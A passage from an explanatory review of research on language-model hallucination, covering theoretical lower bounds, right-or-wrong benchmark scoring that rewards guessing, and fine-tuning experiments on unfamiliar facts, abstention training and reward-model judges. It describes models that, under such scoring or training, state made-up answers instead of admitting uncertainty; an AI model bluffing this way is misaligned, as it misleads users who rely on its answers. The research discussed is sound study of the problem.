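Now suppose that the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and that 20 million of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. The share seen once is 20%. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ share seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

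where |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question and N is the number of training examples. With these figures, the right side is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 18% if the model is calibrated. With only 10,000 statements the third term would be about 0.9, and the bound would guarantee nothing. Country capitals appear many times each, so their share seen once is close to zero and the bound doesn't require any errors on them.

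In this version, the training text can contain any number of "I don't know" answers. That doesn't help much, because a calibrated model can match how often the writers abstain and still guess the rest of the time, as in the earlier example of a labeler who sometimes fails to find the answer.

### Do the bounds apply to chatbots?

Kalai and colleagues say hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though some readers have taken these results to mean that it is always inevitable. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in their sense, because real text often gives a birthday where the program abstains. But calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and by that standard a model that abstains exactly when it is unsure is not badly calibrated.

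*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. But they count any mismatch with the right answer as a hallucination, presumably including abstaining, so the proof doesn't rule out a model that never states a falsehood.

Post-training seems to make models less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, whose confidence on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely before RL and less closely afterwards. They consider this consistent with their theory, in which post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration, though they note that the charts show a different kind of calibration from the one in their theory. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the joint paper, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in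 principle eliminate hallucination.

Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the main assumptions of the 2023 work and prove that a model which produces statements absent from its training data will very probably hallucinate, at close to the rate it produces such statements. A model can avoid this by repeating known facts or abstaining. The result depends heavily on defining a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training text could produce, and on assuming that every unseen statement is equally likely to be one.

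Birthdays nearly meet that condition, but Ron Konopka's occupation doesn't, since some occupations are much more common than others. Kalai and Vempala prove a weaker bound for cases where some unseen facts are more likely than others, and they accept that real-world patterns could lower the minimum hallucination rate.

The bound also explains little about invented book and article titles, a notorious kind of hallucination, because most titles appear in many places and few are seen only once. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their general theorem still covers this case, but using it to predict how often a model will invent titles requires first measuring how badly the model classifies them.

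### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame scoring for the many hallucinations that survive post-training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores nothing. They prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

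"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing false statements.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last two columns below, calculated from its results, show the score per 100 questions with a penalty of one or three points for each wrong answer.

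| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 | −208.3 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than the ordinary GPT-5-mini, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When the instructions encouraged guessing, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate rose by 55.9 points. The additional guesses were therefore right only about 9% of the time, so most of its earlier abstentions were sensible.

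### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability *p* expects p − (1 − p)L from answering. This is above zero when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). To make abstaining the better choice below a confidence threshold *t*, the penalty should therefore be

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while at 70% confidence the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and it should abstain. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold; the *Nature* version has 3.) Giving *t* points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

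Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing this in established benchmarks because developers focus less on separate hallucination tests. They tried stated penalties on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they report that all four still scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering.

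They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On the original questions, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer lost one point. A developer who cares about accuracy rankings would have reason to leave the safeguard out. That supports the argument about incentives, but the experiment didn't train any models. Showing that scoring causes models to guess would require training the same model under different scoring rules.

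### Errors about facts the model has

The bound for arbitrary facts concerns answers that are missing from the training data. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, look at errors that occur even though the model has the facts it needs. They argue that an association which is frequent in pretraining can outweigh what the prompt says. For example, a model asked which physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, may pick Einstein because his name appears so often alongside the theory.

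Hu and colleagues tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, without web search, on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each description fitted both people until a final fact ruled one out. When the models were given only the candidates' names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models made many of these errors even when they could answer separate questions about the relevant facts. On 500 everyday questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%. They give the example of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, where many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home.

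Like the HK+ errors described earlier, these errors show that a model can get a fact wrong even when it knows it. The evidence that pretraining frequencies cause them is weaker. Hu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the two candidates, so only frequency determines which is more likely. The models had also been through post-training, so their error rates alone can't show which stage caused the errors.

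*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) suggests that the training stages after pretraining contribute to hallucination. In 16–47% of the hallucinations it examined in instruction-tuned models, the model had given substantial probability to the correct concept, and the share rose with model size. The paper attributes this pattern to instruction training, which concentrates the model's probabilities on fewer answers.

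### Where the two views conflict

The two views disagree most clearly about what causes the errors. The knowledge-gap argument is that demonstrations of unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess, while the rival view is that the base model already guesses and removing those demonstrations wouldn't stop it. It would help to distinguish the two views if researchers fine-tuned two copies of a base model, one on Known examples only and the other on a mixture of Known and Unknown ones. If the second copy guesses more on new questions, the demonstrations cause some of the guessing, and the pretraining bound doesn't predict that difference.

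But the bound still involves a gap. Gao's equation also applies to people who write pretraining text, so if they count as labelers, the birthday example is a case of the labeler knowing more than the model. Kalai and colleagues do have examples without such a gap. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, can't use a pronoun from earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". It gets at least half of these cases wrong however much text it's trained on.

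The two views also differ on why the errors persist. Gao and Goldberg stress that labelers can't match their demonstrations to what the model knows, while Kalai and colleagues stress the score for abstaining. Both can be right, because they describe different stages of training. Imitation can teach a model to guess even without a score. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing scores better on average than abstaining, even if the answer key is perfect. This would still be true if the judge knew no more than the model, as long as the judge accepted some guesses.

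The scoring argument doesn't explain why a model would withhold something it knows, because when abstaining earns nothing, it never scores better than an answer that might be accepted. A model might withhold what it knows once abstaining earns credit, as in the earlier example of the skeptical judge. The threshold Kalai and colleagues propose therefore works as intended only if the judge can recognize a correct answer. They acknowledge that language models used as judges make mistakes, even in mathematics, but the mistake they describe is accepting long wrong answers, which encourages guessing rather than withholding.

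## Whether fine-tuning on unknown facts makes a model less accurate

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues ran an experiment close to the comparison suggested above between copies of a base model fine-tuned with and without Unknown examples. They fine-tuned copies of PaLM 2-S on sets of questions that differed in how many were Unknown to it, then tested them on the same new questions. Copies trained on more Unknown examples scored lower, but the size of the drop depended heavily on how long training lasted.

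### The 2024 experiment

EntityQuestions has 24 relations, or types of question. Gekhman and colleagues chose 12 at random for training and testing. They held back the other 12 to see whether any harm extended to types of question not used in training, but dropped five that were too similar to the first 12. Occupation, the relation in the Ron Konopka question, was one of the five because it overlaps with "What is [person] famous for?" The remaining seven included "Who founded [organization]?" and "Who is the author of [book]?"

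Every training set had 6,142 examples and the same mix of relations. Without a fixed mix, a set with more Unknown examples would also have had more questions about birthplaces, which are Unknown far more often than countries are. The researchers also removed training examples that shared a subject or an answer with the test set, so a model had to answer the test from what it had stored in pretraining. The new facts were real, because an invented one, such as a false birthplace for Barack Obama, would contradict something the model had already stored rather than teach it something new.

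Gekhman and colleagues trained each copy for 50 epochs (passes through the training set), by which time it could reproduce every training answer. They also scored each copy at the epoch when it did best on a separate set of development questions, usually after 5 to 10 epochs. Developers often end training at that point, which is called early stopping.

### Harmless early, harmful late

Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, however long the model was trained. But a set that is 75% Unknown has only a quarter as many Known examples as a set with no Unknown examples, so the drop may have come from the lack of Known examples rather than from any harm done by the Unknown ones. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest.

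With early stopping, removing the Unknown examples from the training sets made almost no difference to accuracy, so those examples had neither helped nor hurt. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full sets were much less accurate than models trained on only the Known examples, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

This is because the model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones. At its best epoch, it could reproduce most of the Known training answers but few of the Unknown ones. As it later learned the remaining Unknown answers, its accuracy on new questions fell. Long training on Known examples alone reduced accuracy very little, so the length of training can't fully explain the drop.

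Gekhman and colleagues summarized this with a linear formula, fitted to measurements from every epoch and every training set:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of Known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for Unknown examples. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86).

For example, a model fine-tuned on a training set that is half Known and half Unknown might, at an early epoch, have learned 90% of the Known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones. K is then 0.45 and U is 0.05, so the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. When the model has learned every example, K and U are both 0.5 and the prediction drops to 36.4%. Measured accuracy with this training set was 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs, so the formula is two or three points too low at both ends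 but gets the size of the drop roughly right. The formula can't establish by itself that learning Unknown examples causes the drop, because U also rises with training time, and the deletion test is better evidence for that.

### Losing well-known facts

Gekhman and colleagues also trained copies of the model on a single category of example and broke down the test results by category. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent with early stopping, then after 50 epochs. The natural mix has the categories in the same proportions as EntityQuestions, with 36% Unknown.

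| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
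| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

The worst result, in the fourth row, is for a copy trained only on Unknown examples. It answered 95.6% of the test set's 2,464 HighlyKnown questions correctly with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 epochs, a loss of about 980 correct answers. It lost about 440 more on MaybeKnown questions and gained about 200 in the other two categories. But few developers would build a training set like that or train on it for so long. The copy trained on the natural mix lost 1.7 points overall.

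Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall accuracy in the table, which is surprising because the model knows HighlyKnown facts better. The advantage over HighlyKnown examples came mainly from the MaybeKnown test questions, where the model scored 69.9% instead of 60.1%. Perhaps training on questions the model always gets right doesn't teach it to give the right answer consistently when its answers vary, as PaLM 2-S's did between Belmopan and Punta Gorda. Developers may not need to select MaybeKnown examples, though, since the natural mix did just as well with early stopping.

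Accuracy also fell on the seven relations that the training never used. The pattern was the same but weaker. The largest drop was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the trained relations, and the fitted formula was 36.2 + 3.2 × K − 3.0 × U (R² = 0.95). Learning where unfamiliar places are located can therefore make a model worse at naming the founder of an organization. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned to give answers it has no basis for, but general damage to stored facts could also explain it.

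### Teaching the model to say "I don't know"

In another test, Gekhman and colleagues used the training set in which half the examples were Unknown, and replaced the answers to those examples with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs it answered 55.6%, again getting 61.8% of those right. Per 100 test questions, that is about 36 right and 22 wrong answers with early stopping, and about 34 right and 21 wrong after 50 epochs.

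| Answers to the Unknown training examples | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Correct answers, 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know", early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know", 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, training on the relabeled data reduced wrong answers by about 35 per 100 questions and right answers by about 7. The relabeled model would still rank lower on a test that counts only right answers, a scoring method that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

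If the model had abstained at random, accuracy on the remaining questions would have stayed near 43%. The model's abstentions therefore distinguished, to a useful degree, the new questions it couldn't answer from those it could, as the knowledge-gap argument assumes. But labeling took a lot of computation, because finding out which examples were Unknown required more than 15 million attempts in total.

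### What lost accuracy doesn't measure

In the main experiment, every training example has a factual answer, every test answer is marked right or wrong, and the model has no way to abstain. The scores therefore measure how many facts the model can still produce, but not whether it has become more likely to make up an answer when it lacks the fact.

The experiment shows that training on unfamiliar facts does harm, but the harm is somewhat different from what Schulman and Goldberg predicted. The drop in accuracy comes from questions that the base model could answer, whereas they were mainly worried about the ones it couldn't. If training on Unknown examples also made a model more likely to invent birthplaces for people it had never come across, its score would hardly change, because it was already getting those questions wrong. No copy answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

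It also used only one model and updated all of its weights. Other researchers have since tried different models, types of questions and training methods.

### Facts that are obscure rather than new

A fact can be unfamiliar to a model even if it appeared in pretraining. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) compared training 7-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral models on well-known facts with training them on obscure ones. In its most controlled test, the answer to every training question was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set contained questions about popular subjects, such as the occupation of Vanessa Angel, and the other contained questions about obscure ones, such as the occupation of Edwin Wallock. The test questions all had other answers, so a model could not score higher just by learning to output "actor".

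Training on the popular subjects gave 44.5% accuracy, and training on the obscure ones gave 37.4%. The base model scored 20.1% when prompted without examples, so training on obscure facts was still better than no training. The popular set's advantage was larger on less popular test questions, which is the opposite of what would be expected if each training set simply helped most on questions similar to it.

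Ghosal and colleagues tuned the learning rate and early stopping separately for each training set, and the gap remained. This is compatible with the near-zero effect that Gekhman and colleagues found with early stopping, because they removed the unfamiliar examples, while Ghosal and colleagues replaced them with familiar ones. Familiar examples also led to higher accuracy in the PaLM 2-S results, where accuracy with early stopping was 43.6% after training on MaybeKnown examples and 37.5% after training on Unknown ones.

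The evidence conflicts slightly on history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Llama scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half of the examples and 58.8% after training on all of them, so adding the less familiar half did some harm even with early stopping. On the other datasets, training on a well-chosen popular subset worked about as well as training on the full set, or better.

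Ghosal and colleagues suggest that the model learns to guess from the type of question without using the person's name. For example, "actor" is a reasonable guess about anyone's occupation. They proved for a very small model that training on weakly stored facts can shift attention, the weight the model gives to each word of the question, away from the name, which affects every question of the same type. They also found that Llama gave less attention to names after training on obscure subjects. In a simulation where every fact had appeared in pretraining, popular facts still made better training data, though the gap shrank as pretraining went on. This suggests that a weakly stored fact can do this harm even if it isn't new to the model.

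### Wrong answers that the model already believed

Unknown questions may also be harder than Known ones, and that could affect training whatever the model has stored. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, found a way to control for this with multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. They built three training sets of equal size for each model:

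- questions the model answered correctly, with the correct answers;
- questions it got wrong, with the correct answers;
- the same questions it got wrong, with the model's own wrong answers.

Training on the first set gave higher accuracy than training on the second, by an average of 11.3 percentage points on new questions from the same source. The third set has the same questions as the second, but with false answers that the model already believed in place of true answers that it didn't. Training on it also gave higher accuracy than training on the second set, by 5.3 points on new questions from the same source and 7.0 points on questions from other fields, and question difficulty can't explain the difference.

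The multiple-choice results may overstate the effect, however. In the second set, the model's preferred option is always wrong, so the model may learn to avoid its first choice, which would lower its score without any loss of knowledge. After training on such history questions, Mistral-7B got 29% on MMLU questions in the same field, barely better than guessing among four options. But Ren and colleagues reduced the damage by adding the necessary facts to the training questions. This raised average accuracy across three models from 35.6% to 42.8%, which suggests that the missing knowledge was at least part of the problem.

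A mixture of the second and third sets most often did best, so complete agreement with the model's beliefs wasn't ideal either. The best proportion varied by model and subject. This resembles the result for MaybeKnown examples, where the best training data also left the model something to correct.

Ren and colleagues also tested Llama-2-70B, the largest model in these studies. On questions from other fields, it scored an average of 5.5 points lower after fine-tuning on the second set than on the first, compared with 7 to 15 points lower for the three smaller models. The effect therefore persists, though possibly in a weaker form, at 70 billion parameters, which is still a small model by the standards of 2026.

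### Newer models and other conditions

Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the drop on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, where training on Unknown facts lowered accuracy by about 15 points on facts the models had known well. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled what the model knew more directly by inventing people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on some of these facts in extra pretraining and held out the rest as Unknown examples.

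When every training example about one attribute was Unknown, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half after only three epochs, so a short training run isn't necessarily safe. Accuracy also fell on real questions from EntityQuestions.

Dang and colleagues then varied the share of Unknown examples for one attribute from 5% to 100%. When they kept the remaining Known examples about that attribute in the training set, accuracy fell slowly at first and steeply once Unknown examples dominated. When they removed the Known examples, even a small number of Unknown examples severely reduced accuracy. Tests with real facts from EntityQuestions gave very similar results. A company that fine-tunes a model on a range of unreleased products might be in the second situation, since all its examples of that type would be new to the model.

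Avoiding Unknown examples doesn't guarantee that a model keeps what it knows. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two models only on MaybeKnown examples, the approach that had worked best for PaLM 2-S. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 33.0% for Qwen2-7B and from 31.6% to 39.2% for LLaMA3-8B. But about 9% of the facts that Qwen2-7B had known well dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown, compared with about 1% for LLaMA3-8B. No fact dropped that far when Li and colleagues simply tested a model twice, so measurement noise doesn't explain the losses. With 25 epochs of training, Qwen2-7B's accuracy fell back to 30.5%.

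A second round of training recovered a little accuracy. Li and colleagues reclassified the facts after the first round, then trained on those that were now MaybeKnown, along with 20% of the HighlyKnown facts to limit forgetting. This added 0.8 points for Qwen2-7B and 0.4 for LLaMA3-8B, and further rounds produced no additional gain.

### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is cheaper than updating every weight. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model uses

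W = W₀ + BA

Kaplan and colleagues tried this at several sizes and still lost nearly as much as with ordinary fine-tuning, even though limiting how far the weights can change might be expected to protect stored facts.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used the smallest possible adapter to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 new facts. They then sorted about 21,000 questions by how well the model knew the answers, using categories much like SliCK's. After the model learned ten new facts, 24.5% of the questions dropped to a lower category and 2.1% rose to a higher one. The model also began to answer thousands of unrelated questions with "Alençon", a French town. With 3,000 new facts, 23.5% dropped and 22.2% rose, but much of the rise came from the new facts themselves, which were among the test questions. Every run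 lasted ten epochs, and the researchers didn't test whether stopping earlier would have prevented the damage.

Their model could abstain, unlike PaLM 2-S in the main experiment. It declined to answer 15% of the questions before training and almost none after training on ten or more new facts. Practice at answering any question may be enough to stop a model from abstaining, so the unfamiliar facts may not be responsible for this change, even though it looks like the bluffing that Schulman predicted. Training on one new fact alone cut the number of refusals from 3,189 to 758, while training on one new fact and ten well-known ones cut it to zero.

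### When the training data includes refusals

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Stick to What You Know* by keeping the number of refusals in their training data constant. They took conversations written by volunteers and split each response into separate claims. For each factual claim, they asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions and sampled two answers to each. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced an answer that supported it and no more than two produced one that contradicted it.

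They then made three versions of the training data, in which 100%, 50% or none of these factual claims were known. Every version had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people and used language models to check the claims against Wikipedia. The number of unsupported claims below is calculated from their other figures.

| Known claims in the training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
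|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,490 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,540 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,730 | 39.1% |

The model trained only on known claims refused 214 of the 500 requests, while the other two hardly ever refused, although all three were trained on 302 refusals. This difference matches the knowledge-gap argument's prediction much more closely than a drop in accuracy does. Demonstrations full of facts the model didn't know seem to have taught it to write biographies of people it knew little about.

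The higher share of supported claims is harder to interpret, because a model that declines to write about obscure people is left with easier subjects. The model also produced fewer true claims in total. The effect wasn't proportional to the share of unknown claims, whereas for PaLM 2-S it roughly was. Nearly all of the change came between 100% and 50% unknown claims.

Becker and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in a second test, on 500 people, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. As the share of known claims in the training set fell, refusals dropped from 97 to 45 to 22, and the share of supported claims went from 84.7% to 78.7% to 79.0%. The comparison does not control for the number of claims per training response, which averaged 16.5 in the all-known version and 12.6 in the all-unknown version because unknown claims were rarer.

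## Whether the model learns to guess or loses stored facts

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts seems to make models less accurate on facts they already knew, and it may also make them decline fewer questions. A habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman predicted, would explain the drop in refusals. The lost accuracy could instead come from new facts overwriting old ones stored in the same weights. The difference matters to developers because protecting stored facts and training a model to abstain might each solve only one of these problems.

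### A default answer for unfamiliar questions

The best evidence for a habit comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They start from the fact that a model can't easily learn the right answer to a question when pretraining gave it nothing to connect the two. It can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. They call this a "blind guess" and define it as

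P_unf(y) = argmin over P(y) of Σᵢ L(P(y), sᵢ)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples. L is the training loss, and sᵢ is the labeler's answer to example *i* or, in RL, the reward function. P(y) doesn't depend on the question, so the model has a single guess for all unfamiliar questions, including new ones.

In SFT, the loss for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeler's answer. If the model has to guess blindly, it minimizes the average loss by giving each answer a probability equal to how often that answer occurs. Suppose the answers to the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions are half B and half C. Splitting the probability evenly between B and C gives an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69, per question, while spreading it evenly over all four options gives ln 4, or 1.39. The even split between B and C is Gao's average over what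 the labeler might have seen, in the extreme case where all unfamiliar questions look alike to the model.

Kang and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU. They treated a question as less familiar when the pretrained model gave the correct option a lower probability, and they trained two models, each on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions. The first model's training set had answers spread evenly over A to D. The second's differed only in its unfamiliar questions, whose answers were half B and half C. Both models favored the correct option on new questions that were familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each option, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C, whichever option was correct.

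They then used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got more than six of 12 attempts wrong. There were three ways of labeling the training questions:

- the correct answer to every question;
- the correct answer to familiar questions and "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones;
- the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, with correct answers everywhere else.

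On less familiar questions, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second said "I don't know" more often. The third model's mix of answers and abstentions didn't vary with familiarity. It had seen as many abstentions as the second, so the second model's advantage came from having them on the right questions. This agrees with the earlier calculation about a labeler's occasional "I don't know".

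These results show that labels on unfamiliar questions control how a model responds to other unfamiliar questions, but not that unfamiliar questions are needed to create a habit of guessing. Every label in the first TriviaQA set was a definite answer, and a model trained only on definite answers to familiar questions might also never abstain. Kang and colleagues didn't train such a model. The formula is also an idealization, since taken literally it would allow a person's name as the answer to a question about a river. Fine-tuned models presumably guess within the right type of answer, and the paper doesn't establish what happens with questions that are only partly familiar.

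### Rewards that make guessing worthwhile

The same formula applies to RL, where the best blind guess is the response with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues trained models under two reward schemes. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, but one also deducted 3 points for abstaining, while the other deducted none.

On a four-option question, a random guess earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. Abstaining earns −3 under the first scheme and 0 under the second, so a model with no idea of the answer should guess under the first and abstain under the second. Under the second scheme, answering is better than abstaining only when the model is more than 60% likely to be right. On both MMLU and TriviaQA, as questions became less familiar, models trained under the first scheme increasingly guessed at random, and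 models trained under the second increasingly abstained. All of them had first gone through SFT that included abstentions, so they already abstained sometimes and RL could reward it.

Kalai and colleagues' case against right-or-wrong scoring lacked this comparison. The answer key reflected the same level of knowledge in both runs, so a difference in the labeler's knowledge can't explain the difference in guessing. The experiment therefore supports both the rival view about scoring and the idea of a default response.

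### Judges with a default of their own

A judge can be a trained model too, usually called a reward model, and it may have to score claims it can't check. Kang and colleagues trained judges on question-and-answer pairs in which half of the familiar answers were correct. The unfamiliar answers were all correct for one judge and all incorrect for another. On new unfamiliar pairs, the first judge tended to accept every answer and the second tended to reject every answer, regardless of whether the answers were correct.

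They expected false acceptances to do more damage, because RL then rewards the model for inventing things. To test this, they trained Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and summaries of book and film plots. A judge gave 2 points for each true claim and subtracted 3 for each false one. The judge was also built on Llama 2 7B and was trained on 10,000 responses that an automated fact-checker had marked.

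The standard judge learned from responses written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Some of these contained true claims that Llama could not verify, and their high marks could teach the judge to give unfamiliar claims high marks too. The "conservative" judge learned from Llama's own responses instead. Most of what Llama writes about unfamiliar topics is false, so this judge learned to associate unfamiliar claims with low marks.

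| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then RL with the standard judge | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then RL with the conservative judge | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative judge made at least as many true claims as the model trained with SFT alone, and far fewer false ones. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The other model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is nearly right (it was a television show).

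The standard judge's problem is a knowledge gap between it and the fact-checker that marked its training data, rather than between a labeler and the model that writes the answers. The fact-checker could look things up but the judge couldn't, so the judge had to learn a default for claims beyond its knowledge, as the TriviaQA models did for questions beyond theirs.

### New facts that push out old ones

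Kaplan and colleagues make the strongest case for overwriting. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions from EntityQuestions, such as which country a place is in or what language an artwork is in, and tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. The 15-point drop mentioned earlier came as the model learned the Unknown answers. Without the Unknown examples, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B ended 11 or 12 points below copies trained only on Known examples.

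Kaplan and colleagues trained only some of the model's weights to test whether the harm came from seeing unfamiliar answers or from learning them. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many facts. The table gives the 1.5B model's accuracy in percent at the end of training.

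| Weights trained | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Two of the three feed-forward matrices | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| All feed-forward | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, with no Unknown examples | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

The attention-only model trained on the same 8,000 unfamiliar answers as the others, but it learned almost none of them and lost very little of what it knew. So training on unfamiliar questions doesn't by itself account for the drop in accuracy. Models that learned more new facts also lost more old ones. Training only the attention weights is a less reliable way to prevent forgetting in larger models. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all of the attention weights still taught the model enough new facts to cause forgetting, and training had to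 be limited to a single attention matrix to prevent it.

This result complicates Goldberg's view that memorizing unfamiliar answers is harmless. Here the memorizing did the harm.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Freezing weights is no use to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. For that, Kaplan and colleagues used a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is an earlier copy of the model, with nothing extra in its prompt. They trained on Known examples for one epoch, froze a copy, and then trained on everything with the loss

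L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ × L_distill(θ; θ₁)

The first term rewards reproducing the labeler's answers. The second penalizes the model, with weights θ, for moving its output probabilities away from those of the frozen copy θ₁, and λ sets its strength. With this penalty, accuracy on held-out known facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, and the model still learned 93.4% of the Unknown facts.

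Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well. The best of several such methods, including low-rank adapters, ended at 83% on held-out facts, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Restricting the distillation penalty to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. This suggests that self-distillation works better because it protects the ranking of plausible answers, such as Italy over Greece.

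They also trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the project that Schulman expected to make small models hallucinate more. Alpaca's responses include facts in passing, along with advice and other writing.

| Model | Known facts answered correctly | Responses preferred by a judge |
|---|---|---|
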